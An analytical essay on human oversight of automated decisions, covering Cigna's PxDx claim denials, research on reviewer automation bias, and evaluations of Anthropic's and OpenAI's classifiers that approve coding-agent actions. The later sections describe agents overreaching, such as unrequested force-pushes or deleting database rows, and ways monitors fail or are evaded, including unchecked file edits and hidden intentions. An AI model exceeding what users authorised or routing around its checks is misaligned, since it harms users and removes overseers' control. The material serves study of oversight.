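The agency has to find out which of these applies before it pays for a remedy, because more time won't help a reviewer who can't see the payslips, and a reviewer with only ninety seconds can't make use of the full file.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely too much on a machine, and other research in which having to answer for their decisions made them rely on it less. They distinguish *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, from *commission errors*, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

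### Cigna's batches of refusals

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, refused some small claims. Software compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis code. If the combination is on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the company pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a *medical director*, a doctor the company employs to review claims. Cigna calls the process PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis".

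According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Former employees said that doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files.

If these accounts are right, the doctors had neither the time nor the information to disagree. Cigna also sent them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which would not have encouraged them to read each case.

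Former executives said an ordinary refusal, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small bills without reviewing them. PxDx cut the cost of a review to almost nothing by leaving out the part that could catch a mistake. In 2014, Cigna considered adding to PxDx a test for nerve damage that it was then paying for in every case. It estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal.

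Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to find one. An outside reviewer read his medical record and overturned the decision seven months after the test.

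Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of fairly cheap procedures. In a longer reply, Cigna says that there are about 50 of these procedures and that it pays 94 per cent of the claims automatically. It also says that the check doesn't deny anyone care, because it happens after treatment, and that the doctor's office can resubmit the claim with a corrected code. Cigna adds that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims and that the software only matches codes, without algorithms or AI. The software's simplicity matters less than it might seem. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* quotes a health-law advocate who thinks very simple rule-based systems do much of the harm.

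The 94 per cent figure also doesn't address the complaint, which is about the other 6 per cent. PxDx is one-way automation, like Canada's visa system, and it protects people only if the doctor sometimes decides not to refuse a claim.

### What the court has decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, first dealt with who could challenge PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter after every PxDx refusal and had sent none to three of the six plaintiffs. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so the court found that PxDx hadn't handled their claims and that they couldn't sue over it. A patient who suspects that nobody read her claim may therefore need the insurer's own records to prove it.

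Judge Dale Drozd also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. Courthouse News reports that the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. But he let three plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to them, because their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In his view, a process in which the director merely "pushes the button" would conflict with the plan's plain language.

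InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* calls this a partial summary judgment, but the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss. At that stage a court generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he hasn't decided how carefully the doctors worked.

Cigna disputes the plaintiffs' account of that work. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides wrote for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The company says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal. A doctor can check very quickly whether two codes match a policy, and arguably that check doesn't need a doctor, but someone has to open the patient's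 file to decide whether that patient needed the test.

The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the parties filed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in August, would give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of a class of patients. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Other patients are suing over PxDx in Connecticut.

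### Green's case against relying on reviewers

If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors never tried to review the claims. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that even reviewers who do try usually fail.

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. A nominal human signature may be enough to avoid the restrictions on "solely" automated decisions. Green thinks emphasising discretion is no better, because people typically override algorithms in harmful ways. His examples include the many judges in Kentucky who rejected recommendations to release defendants.

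Policies that call for meaningful input usually require the reviewer to have authority, understand the system and weigh all the relevant evidence. Green finds problems with each requirement. Judges already have the authority. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong, and in one study people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its errors. Automation bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to check. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate.

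Training does not remove one problem behind these findings. An agency often adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green considers checking the algorithm's predictions harder than making the predictions oneself.

Green also objects that when a human check fails to catch a system's error, the blame falls on the check. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the police investigation. Green holds the companies and the chief more responsible, since they had chosen to supply and use an unreliable system. If the grant agency's model wrongly refuses a family, the agency's director could similarly blame the reviewer, who had three minutes to read the file.

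Green would require an agency to justify its algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. The grant agency would have to measure how often its reviewers catch errors before it launched the system. This is demanding, but the alternative is to rely on an untested safeguard.

### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that rates most reports from 1 to 20, based on records such as the family's earlier contact with child welfare services. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the worker can skip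 the investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

For a time, the tool calculated some scores wrongly, partly because database queries returned zeros in error. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what each score should have been and compared it with what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 reports, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

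| Reports | Share that workers chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| All with the "mandatory" label | 66% |
| With the label by mistake | 57% |
| Shown as 11 to 15, true score higher | Almost 60% |
| Shown as 11 to 15, all others | About 30% |

The workers paid some attention to the tool. After the launch, they investigated 71 per cent of the reports that qualified for the label, up from 58 per cent before, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent.

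The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When they investigated a report with a score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher, the county later offered the family services in more than half of cases, compared with 15 per cent for other reports in that range. This suggests that the workers had noticed a real risk. When the label appeared by mistake, they investigated only nine percentage points less often than they did for the label in general. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear sign that workers discounted inflated scores.

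Some of the 57 per cent were probably good decisions, because a report can deserve an investigation without qualifying for the mandatory label. We therefore can't conclude that the workers' catch rate was 43 per cent.

### What the workers knew that the tool didn't

Green mentions the Allegheny result but treats it as an exception. The information available to the Allegheny workers helps reconcile the two sets of findings. They had the details of the call and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct family history. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. If the tool had counted a family's past cases as zero, a worker could look them up and see that the low score made no sense.

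De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but they couldn't vary them to find out which ones mattered. They also count a score as wrong only if it differs from what the tool should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family, and the study gives little evidence on whether the workers could tell. Green's argument is strongest for that kind of error, because to catch it the reviewer has to predict better than a model that is working as designed.

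This suggests that the grant agency should divide the work between reviewers and audits. A reviewer has a good chance of catching a misread payslip or a missing letter, especially if she can phone the employer. She is much less likely to notice that the model gives too much weight to self-employment, because she sees one claim at a time. The agency needs to audit many claims to find that.

The Allegheny workers also declined to investigate about a third of the reports with the mandatory label, even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time. Making it harder to disagree doesn't always stop people, at least when they have good information and can realistically get approval. Nobody knows how many more reports the workers would have declined to investigate if they hadn't needed approval.

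### An answer before the machine's answer

Green doubts that design can solve the problem, but he considers some designs promising. One is to ask the reviewer for a preliminary decision before she sees the algorithm's suggestion. He cites experiments in which such prompts, known as *cognitive forcing functions*, improved the decisions people made with an algorithm's help.

The grant agency could hide the model's recommendation until the reviewer has read the file and entered "pay", "reduce" or "refuse". She would then see the recommendation and make her final decision. The log would keep her first answer, the recommendation and her final decision, which would also help the agency find out what is going wrong.

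Suppose the reviewer receives 100 claims that the model wrongly recommends refusing. She first decides to pay 60 of them, but changes her mind about 15 after seeing the recommendations. Her catch rate is 45 per cent, and the agency can see from the log that she gave up 15 correct decisions because of the model. If she had initially decided to pay only 45 and kept to those decisions, her catch rate would be the same, but the agency would need to look for the cause in her files or workload instead.

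A reviewer in a hurry can defeat this design by entering "refuse" every time and waiting for the model's answer. The log would show this too, if somebody checks it. Reviews also take longer with this design, so the agency can't introduce it and keep the same daily target.

### Reasons for agreeing, and fewer decisions

Some agencies require written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Green thinks researchers should test whether these requirements help. The danger, as with Kentucky's judges, is that agreeing with the system becomes easier than overriding it.

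The grant agency could ask reviewers for the same kind of reason whether they agree or disagree with the assessment, and require it to mention a fact from the file. A reviewer can write "I agree with the assessment" without opening the file, but it's hard to write "The March payslip shows regular pay above the limit" without opening the payslip. If Cigna had asked its doctors which entry in the patient's record made a test unnecessary, they couldn't have answered in 1.2 seconds.

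If writing a reason takes a minute, requiring one on all 2,000 high-risk claims would take 2,000 minutes a month, while requiring one on a random tenth of agreements would take at most 200. The accountability research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite gives some indirect support for requiring reasons, but it didn't test compulsory reasons for agreement. Reviewers may also paste the same sentence into every claim, so the agency should search for duplicates.

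It may also help to combine related decisions into one review. Suppose a claimant applies separately for help with rent, heating and food. In three separate ten-minute reviews, officials would read her payslips three times. One official reviewing the claims together could perhaps decide all three in eighteen minutes, and would be more likely to notice any contradictions between them.

Signing in batches isn't the same thing. Fifty refusals that a doctor signs with one click are still fifty decisions about different patients.

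The cost of reviews gives managers a strong reason to want fewer of them. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a column by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Pan wants banks to put human judgement where it changes the outcome, though he accepts that a checkpoint may have to stay for accountability even if people rarely intervene. He works for a technology vendor, and the estimate covers one kind of agent. It also doesn't show that people decide better when they decide less often, so the agency should test that before it reorganises its queue.

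### How many minutes a claim gets

Suppose the agency has four reviewers, each of whom spends six hours a day on claims for twenty days a month. Together they have 28,800 minutes a month, or 14.4 minutes for each of the 2,000 high-risk claims. If a cautious director lowers the risk threshold so that reviewers get 8,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims, they have 3.6 minutes for each.

Having people review four times as many claims can catch fewer mistakes if they have less time for each one. Suppose the model is wrong about 200 of the 2,000 high-risk claims and 60 of the 6,000 extra ones, and that reviewers catch 60 per cent of mistakes when they spend 14.4 minutes on a claim but 15 per cent when they spend 3.6. Reviewing only the high-risk claims would then catch 120 mistakes, while reviewing all 8,000 in the same total time would catch 39.

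| | Reviewers see 2,000 | Reviewers see 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per claim | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Mistakes among those claims | 200 | 260 |
| Mistakes that reviewers catch | 120 | 39 |
| Mistakes left, out of 260 | 140 | 221 |

The catch rates are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact figures. The reviewers would have to catch at least 46 per cent of the mistakes in a quarter of the time to do as well as before.

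Reviewers may have less than 14.4 minutes for each high-risk claim, because they may also have other work. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, the high-risk claims need 24,000 minutes a month. Checking 400 automatic payments takes another 4,800, which leaves the office no time for appeals or sick leave. If one reviewer is away for the whole month, the other three have 10.8 minutes for each high-risk claim, even if they check no automatic payments.

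The agency can protect review time by capping each reviewer at, say, 30 claims a day, which is six hours at 12 minutes each. If more claims arrive, a backlog will form. That is bad for claimants, but the director can see it and hire someone. Without a cap, she may never notice that reviews have shrunk from 12 minutes to four. The cap should come with emergency access for families who can't wait.

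Protected time doesn't guarantee attention, and the agency still has to find out whether 12 minutes is enough. It could give reviewers old claims with known answers and compare how many mistakes they catch in 4, 8 and 12 minutes.

### Planted test cases

The agency can also put claims with known answers into the ordinary queue. Airports test screeners in a similar way, with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. The fault in Allegheny County was an accidental test of this kind. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that setting up such an experiment with real reports would be unethical, because a child could be harmed. The agency's planted claims therefore have to be copies of old ones, with new names and no connection to the payment system.

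A month's test might use 100 planted claims, 50 with a wrong recommendation and 50 with a correct one. The correct ones are necessary because a reviewer who overrode everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If the four reviewers together catch 30 of the 50 mistakes, their measured catch rate is 60 per cent, and the true rate is probably between 46 and 72 per cent. Each reviewer would see only 12 or 13 mistakes, so the agency needs about four months of tests to measure one person as precisely. At 12 minutes per claim, the test takes 1,200 minutes a month, or a sixth of one reviewer's time.

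The planted mistakes should resemble the ones the model makes. If every test case has an absurd error, such as a monthly income of £90,000, reviewers will score well and still miss the redundancy payments. Planting too many mistakes may also make the measured catch rate too high, because reviewers who keep finding them may become more alert than usual. If the model is wrong about only 20 of 2,000 real claims, adding 50 wrong ones more than triples the mistakes in the queue.

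Staff should know that the tests exist, but not which claims are tests. If managers use the results mainly to punish people, reviewers will warn each other about claims they suspect are tests, and scores will rise without the real reviews improving. Managers can learn more from the pattern of misses. If all four reviewers overlook redundancy payments but catch wrong addresses, the fault is probably in what the screen shows them.

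## Replacing the user's approval with an automatic check

If planted tests show that reviewers miss most mistakes, an organisation can try to improve the reviews or let software do the approving. Anthropic chose software for Claude Code, its programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. The agent used to ask the user before nearly every edit or command. In *auto mode*, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, a second AI model called the *classifier* answers most of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents the mode as a safer alternative to switching off the permission checks altogether.

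Each request is for the user's authorization, so auto mode moves many actions from the review tier to the automatic tier, where one model checks the actions another proposes.

### The three tiers and the two-stage check

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an action falls into one of three tiers:

1. *Safe tools and user rules.* Claude Code reads and searches files without asking, since this changes nothing. It also does whatever the user has allowed in advance.
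2. *Edits inside the project.* It changes files in the project folder without a check, because developers normally keep earlier versions and can undo the change.
3. *Everything else.* Shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

The user's own rules could leave the classifier with little to check. A developer tired of prompts may have allowed every command that starts with "python", and a Python script can delete files or send them anywhere. Auto mode sets aside rules this broad and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, changes to some sensitive files, including the agent's own settings, now go to the classifier even if the files are inside the project.

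The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. The action runs unless the filter flags it, in which case the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and its second answer determines whether the action runs.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Otherwise the agent might persuade the classifier to approve an action it should block, or a web page could contain instructions aimed at the classifier. But this means the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent wants to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the agent may have looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts that the software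 collects itself, such as whether a command would discard work the developer hasn't saved to the project's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions, and auto mode resumes once she approves one. If the agent is running with no user present, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest of its work.

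### Actions that auto mode won't approve

Some actions stay blocked whatever the user says. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists sending code or passwords to an outside destination among the actions the classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

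Commands to delete the whole disk or the user's home folder normally bypass the classifier. In a terminal, Claude Code asks the user for approval instead, and refuses the command if she doesn't answer within two minutes. After three unanswered requests, it refuses such commands without asking until she sends another message.

The classifier also blocks many actions unless the user has clearly authorized them. These include releasing new code to real users, granting people access and *force-pushing*, which can overwrite a project's shared history. The agent also may not approve its own proposed changes to a project, a rule that applies the principle of separation of duties.

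According to Anthropic's documentation, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous to clear a block. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because the user hasn't named the branch, or line of development, that the agent may overwrite. Each approval normally covers one action.

Refusals are less secure. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier should block any push until she changes her mind. But it finds her instruction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If the shortened version omits her instruction, the classifier will no longer enforce it. Anthropic sensibly recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen, but a user who has just typed a plain instruction may not realise she needs one.

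### What the classifier missed in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

The fast filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the overreaching ones. With the slower check added, the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions but missed 17 per cent of the overreaching ones. The slower check therefore prevented about 810 wrong blocks in every 10,000 harmless actions, but let through roughly five more of the 52 overreaching ones.

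With so few cases, the 17 per cent figure corresponds to about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request that the agent "clean up" a proposed change as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of an earlier action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

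Even if the classifier blocks only a small share of harmless actions, most of its blocks can be wrong. If ten in every 10,000 actions overreach, the classifier would stop about eight of them, along with 40 harmless actions. Five out of six blocks would then be false alarms, so a user who approved every blocked action without reading it would usually be right.

Wrong blocks alone could explain a figure from Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode. About 10 per cent of its sessions contained at least one block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. At a 0.4 per cent error rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 per cent chance of at least one wrong block. Gusto would have to check the blocked actions to know how many were blocked correctly.

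### How people had been using the prompts

Anthropic reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. By contrast, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented. Plans are easier to read than commands, and users have opinions about them. But some of those rejections must have been about taste, so the figure doesn't show that people would notice a danger hidden in a plan.

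A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62 per cent of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. For these users, auto mode adds a check where there was none.

Knowing about the risks of agents doesn't seem to make developers review their actions more carefully. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 147 of 201 developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Their odds of approving actions without close review were 2.76 times those of other developers, after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers in safety-critical work also reported less careful approval for six of seven types of action. These self-reports can't establish cause, but they suggest that warning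 developers about past incidents is a weak remedy.

User approval fails partly because the prompt doesn't always show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't convey what the command would do (some reports involved both). A request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains.

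### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare people with the classifier directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier stopped 937 (89 per cent). The classifier stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped 6 that the classifier had allowed. Both therefore stopped 137 (143 − 6), and neither stopped the remaining 110.

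| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or a person could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943. Asking a person about every command as well as running the classifier would therefore have stopped only 6 more, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

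The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of all the commands. If their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they stopped only six. Apparently the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to spot.

If Claude Code had shown testers the classifier's blocks and let them overrule it, and they had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have let through 800 of the 937 blocked commands. A warning would probably have made them more careful, but Anthropic didn't test that. An organisation that adds an automatic check to human review has to decide which can overrule the other, and here that decision matters more than whether to keep the human review at all.

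The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but some of the drop could arise because people who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The study has serious limits. Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison. The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. A developer with three weeks of her own work in the folder might check commands more carefully. But people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so the testers may have been either more or less careful than real users. The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", which suits a classifier whose rules list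 the kinds of command Anthropic considers dangerous. The results cover only dangerous commands, with no figure for harmless ones wrongly refused.

Still, the gap between 14 and 89 per cent is wide. Even if real developers stopped four times as many as the testers did, that would be only about 54 per cent.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used a model to grade how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

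Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions were flagged as well as how many were harmful. Suppose each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions. The shares would be about 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. People also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The data are consistent with auto mode being safer, but they are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

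Adversarial testing has given mixed results. None of 720 attempts succeeded in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, but Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes small-scale attacks by an outside researcher that later succeeded.

### Two independent evaluations

The best-known outside test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced less favourable results. It used 128 requests for work on computer systems that made the user's aim clear but not the target or the acceptable risk. It assessed 253 actions the agent took and found that auto mode failed to stop 81 per cent of the unsafe ones.

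One reason is that the classifier never receives second-tier actions, the edits inside the project, which made up 36.8 per cent of all actions. When the usual command for a job wasn't available, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the state of the system. Anthropic had exempted such edits because a developer can undo them, but undoing an edit doesn't help if another program has already acted on the file.

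The classifier also performed badly on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 29.7 per cent of the unsafe ones and 31.9 per cent of the safe ones, so on these requests a block gave practically no information about whether the action was safe.

Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17 per cent figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They also tested an early version. But asking the user makes most sense when a request is ambiguous. If a user says "clean up the old files", only she knows which ones she meant, and a better classifier can at most detect that the request needs clarification.

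*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points to a different weakness. The command "make clean" deletes whatever the project's build file specifies, which may be a folder of temporary files in one project and the source code in another. An approver that reads only the command can't tell these cases apart, and neither can a person who sees the same text in a prompt.

The proposed remedy, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It then shows a separate model which files changed, which sensitive files the command read and whether the command tried to contact another computer. If that model approves, Caper keeps the changes. If not, Caper restores the copy to its earlier state and tells the agent why.

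| Check inside Claude Code | Harm in 682 risky tasks | Harm in 102 tasks with damage hidden in a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper in its place | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Without any approval, the figures in the researchers' own test software were 19.7 and 71.6 per cent. Auto mode therefore seems to have prevented some harm, but little when the damage was hidden in a tool. For a fair comparison, Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, with an agent from another company, so their figures are better evidence about Anthropic's design than about the product its customers use.

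A stricter check wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers gave an approving model the whole conversation but no information about the commands' effects, it blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless commands that were identical to the dangerous ones. Caper's own version, which had that information, blocked 1 per cent of them.

Caper has limits too. Its inventors did the testing, it checks only shell commands, and it has to cut the copy off from the network because it can't take back an email. A script could also behave well in the trial run and badly later.

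### OpenAI's version in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its Codex agent in April 2026. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit certain files but by default can't reach the internet. Auto-review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox. When the agent asks to do something outside it, a separate Codex agent decides whether to allow the action.

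*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of such a check with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of 3, so auto-review reduced interruptions by a factor of 240, in line with OpenAI's claim of roughly 200.

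Auto-review approves about 99 per cent of requests, while Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent. Like an override rate, an approval rate doesn't show how good the approver is. OpenAI also measured Auto-review's rate on requests that users had approved, so it mostly shows that the software agrees with users who may not have read what they approved.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused the action in 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which an agent overreached. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83 per cent, which came from real cases.

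The two companies made opposite choices about what the checker may read. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that gets the results of the agent's earlier actions and some of the agent's messages to the user, and can look things up. It can trace where a job number came from, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written.

Codex interrupts the agent after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The user can override a refusal, but only for that exact action and one retry. Auto-review then takes the user's approval into account when it checks the retry, but can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users permit that kind of action. The software therefore makes the final decision in the most serious cases, which Anthropic's experiment suggests is safer, as long as the policy is right.

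OpenAI warns that Auto-review provides no guarantees and isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody checks its actions.

### Less approving, more interrupting

Before auto mode existed, Anthropic studied how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that new users approved all its actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. jc-aiwiki's summary of the study puts the interruption rate at 5 per cent after ten sessions and about 9 per cent for experienced users.

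Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes people who let the agent work by itself and step in when something looks unusual. That may be a better use of attention than approving each step. People who step in after the agent has started can still keep a long task from going wrong, but they can't recall a file it has already sent.

The rise in automatic approval doesn't necessarily reflect greater trust, either. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (republished by The Greek Courier, 2026), Anthropic notes that the product asked about every action by default, so some users may just have been changing the setting to suit themselves. People who disliked the agent's work are also unlikely to have reached 750 sessions.

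### From an option to the default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and the current version starts interactive terminal sessions in it on every plan. But sessions start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law (HIPAA). Runs with no user present also start in manual mode, and Claude Code refuses anything in them that would need approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance. Users who had chosen another default can keep it.

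On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company used its tests of Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the August figures, including the 89 per cent, apply only to Claude Code. An agent that books appointments or answers letters will make different mistakes from one that writes software, and a developer's version history won't undo them.

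A default also changes who made the choice. A developer who turned on auto mode in March had decided to accept its risks, but someone who opened the program in September and missed the one-time notice authorized it without knowing.

### Whose approval the classifier can replace

Anthropic's assessment of the classifier depends on whom it compares it with. In March it called auto mode a clear improvement for people who had turned off the checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed each action carefully. In August it compared the classifier with typical users and found it as good or better on every measure. Both assessments can be true, so an organisation needs to know how carefully its own users review actions.

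The strongest argument for the classifier is that it checks the two-hundredth command as closely as the first. That consistency also means that if it misclassifies a certain kind of request, it does so for every customer, whereas a tired developer who misses a dangerous command does so on one computer. Anthropic also supplies both the agent and the check, so its customers depend on one company to find the faults in its own product.

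People who use auto mode daily still approve some actions themselves. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed several of them for *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic. An engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. One at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they are sent, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. In the last two cases, the messages go to someone else, and the user's authorization can't replace that person's consent.

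The grant agency could let a classifier approve its agent's file searches and drafts. The classifier couldn't replace the reviewer where the law requires a person to be involved in a refusal, because a second model's approval is still automated. The agency could add a classifier there as an extra check, and the testers' results show what to measure first.

Suppose officials stop 60 of 100 planted mistakes and the classifier stops 70. If 35 mistakes are in both groups, together they stop 95 and the agency should keep both. If the classifier's 70 include all 60 that the officials stop, the officials add nothing on these mistakes. The catch rates are the same in both cases, so the agency has to record which mistakes each of them stops to tell the cases apart.

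## Whether delegating easy cases weakens oversight of hard ones

The grant agency lets its model pay 8,000 ordinary claims a month so that reviewers can concentrate on the other 2,000. This works only if reviewers stay good at judging difficult claims when they no longer see ordinary ones, and automation researchers disagree about whether they do.

### Two predictions about the same reviewers

The case for delegation is that a reviewer who reads only the high-risk claims can spend five times as long on each as one who reads every claim. She also has more reason to look carefully, because mistakes are more common in the claims she reads. If the model is wrong about 200 of the high-risk claims and 16 of the low-risk ones, one high-risk claim in ten has a mistake, compared with about one in 46 of all claims.

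The argument against delegating easy cases is that a caseworker learns what a strange claim looks like by handling ordinary ones. An odd deduction on a payslip stands out to someone who has seen fifty payslips from the same employer that week. Without those claims she gets less practice, and she may not hear that the employer changed its payslips in May. She still answers for the outcome of the hard cases, but she has less and less say in what the system does. The agency likes the savings and moves more claims to the automatic tier, until nobody is left who could take them back.

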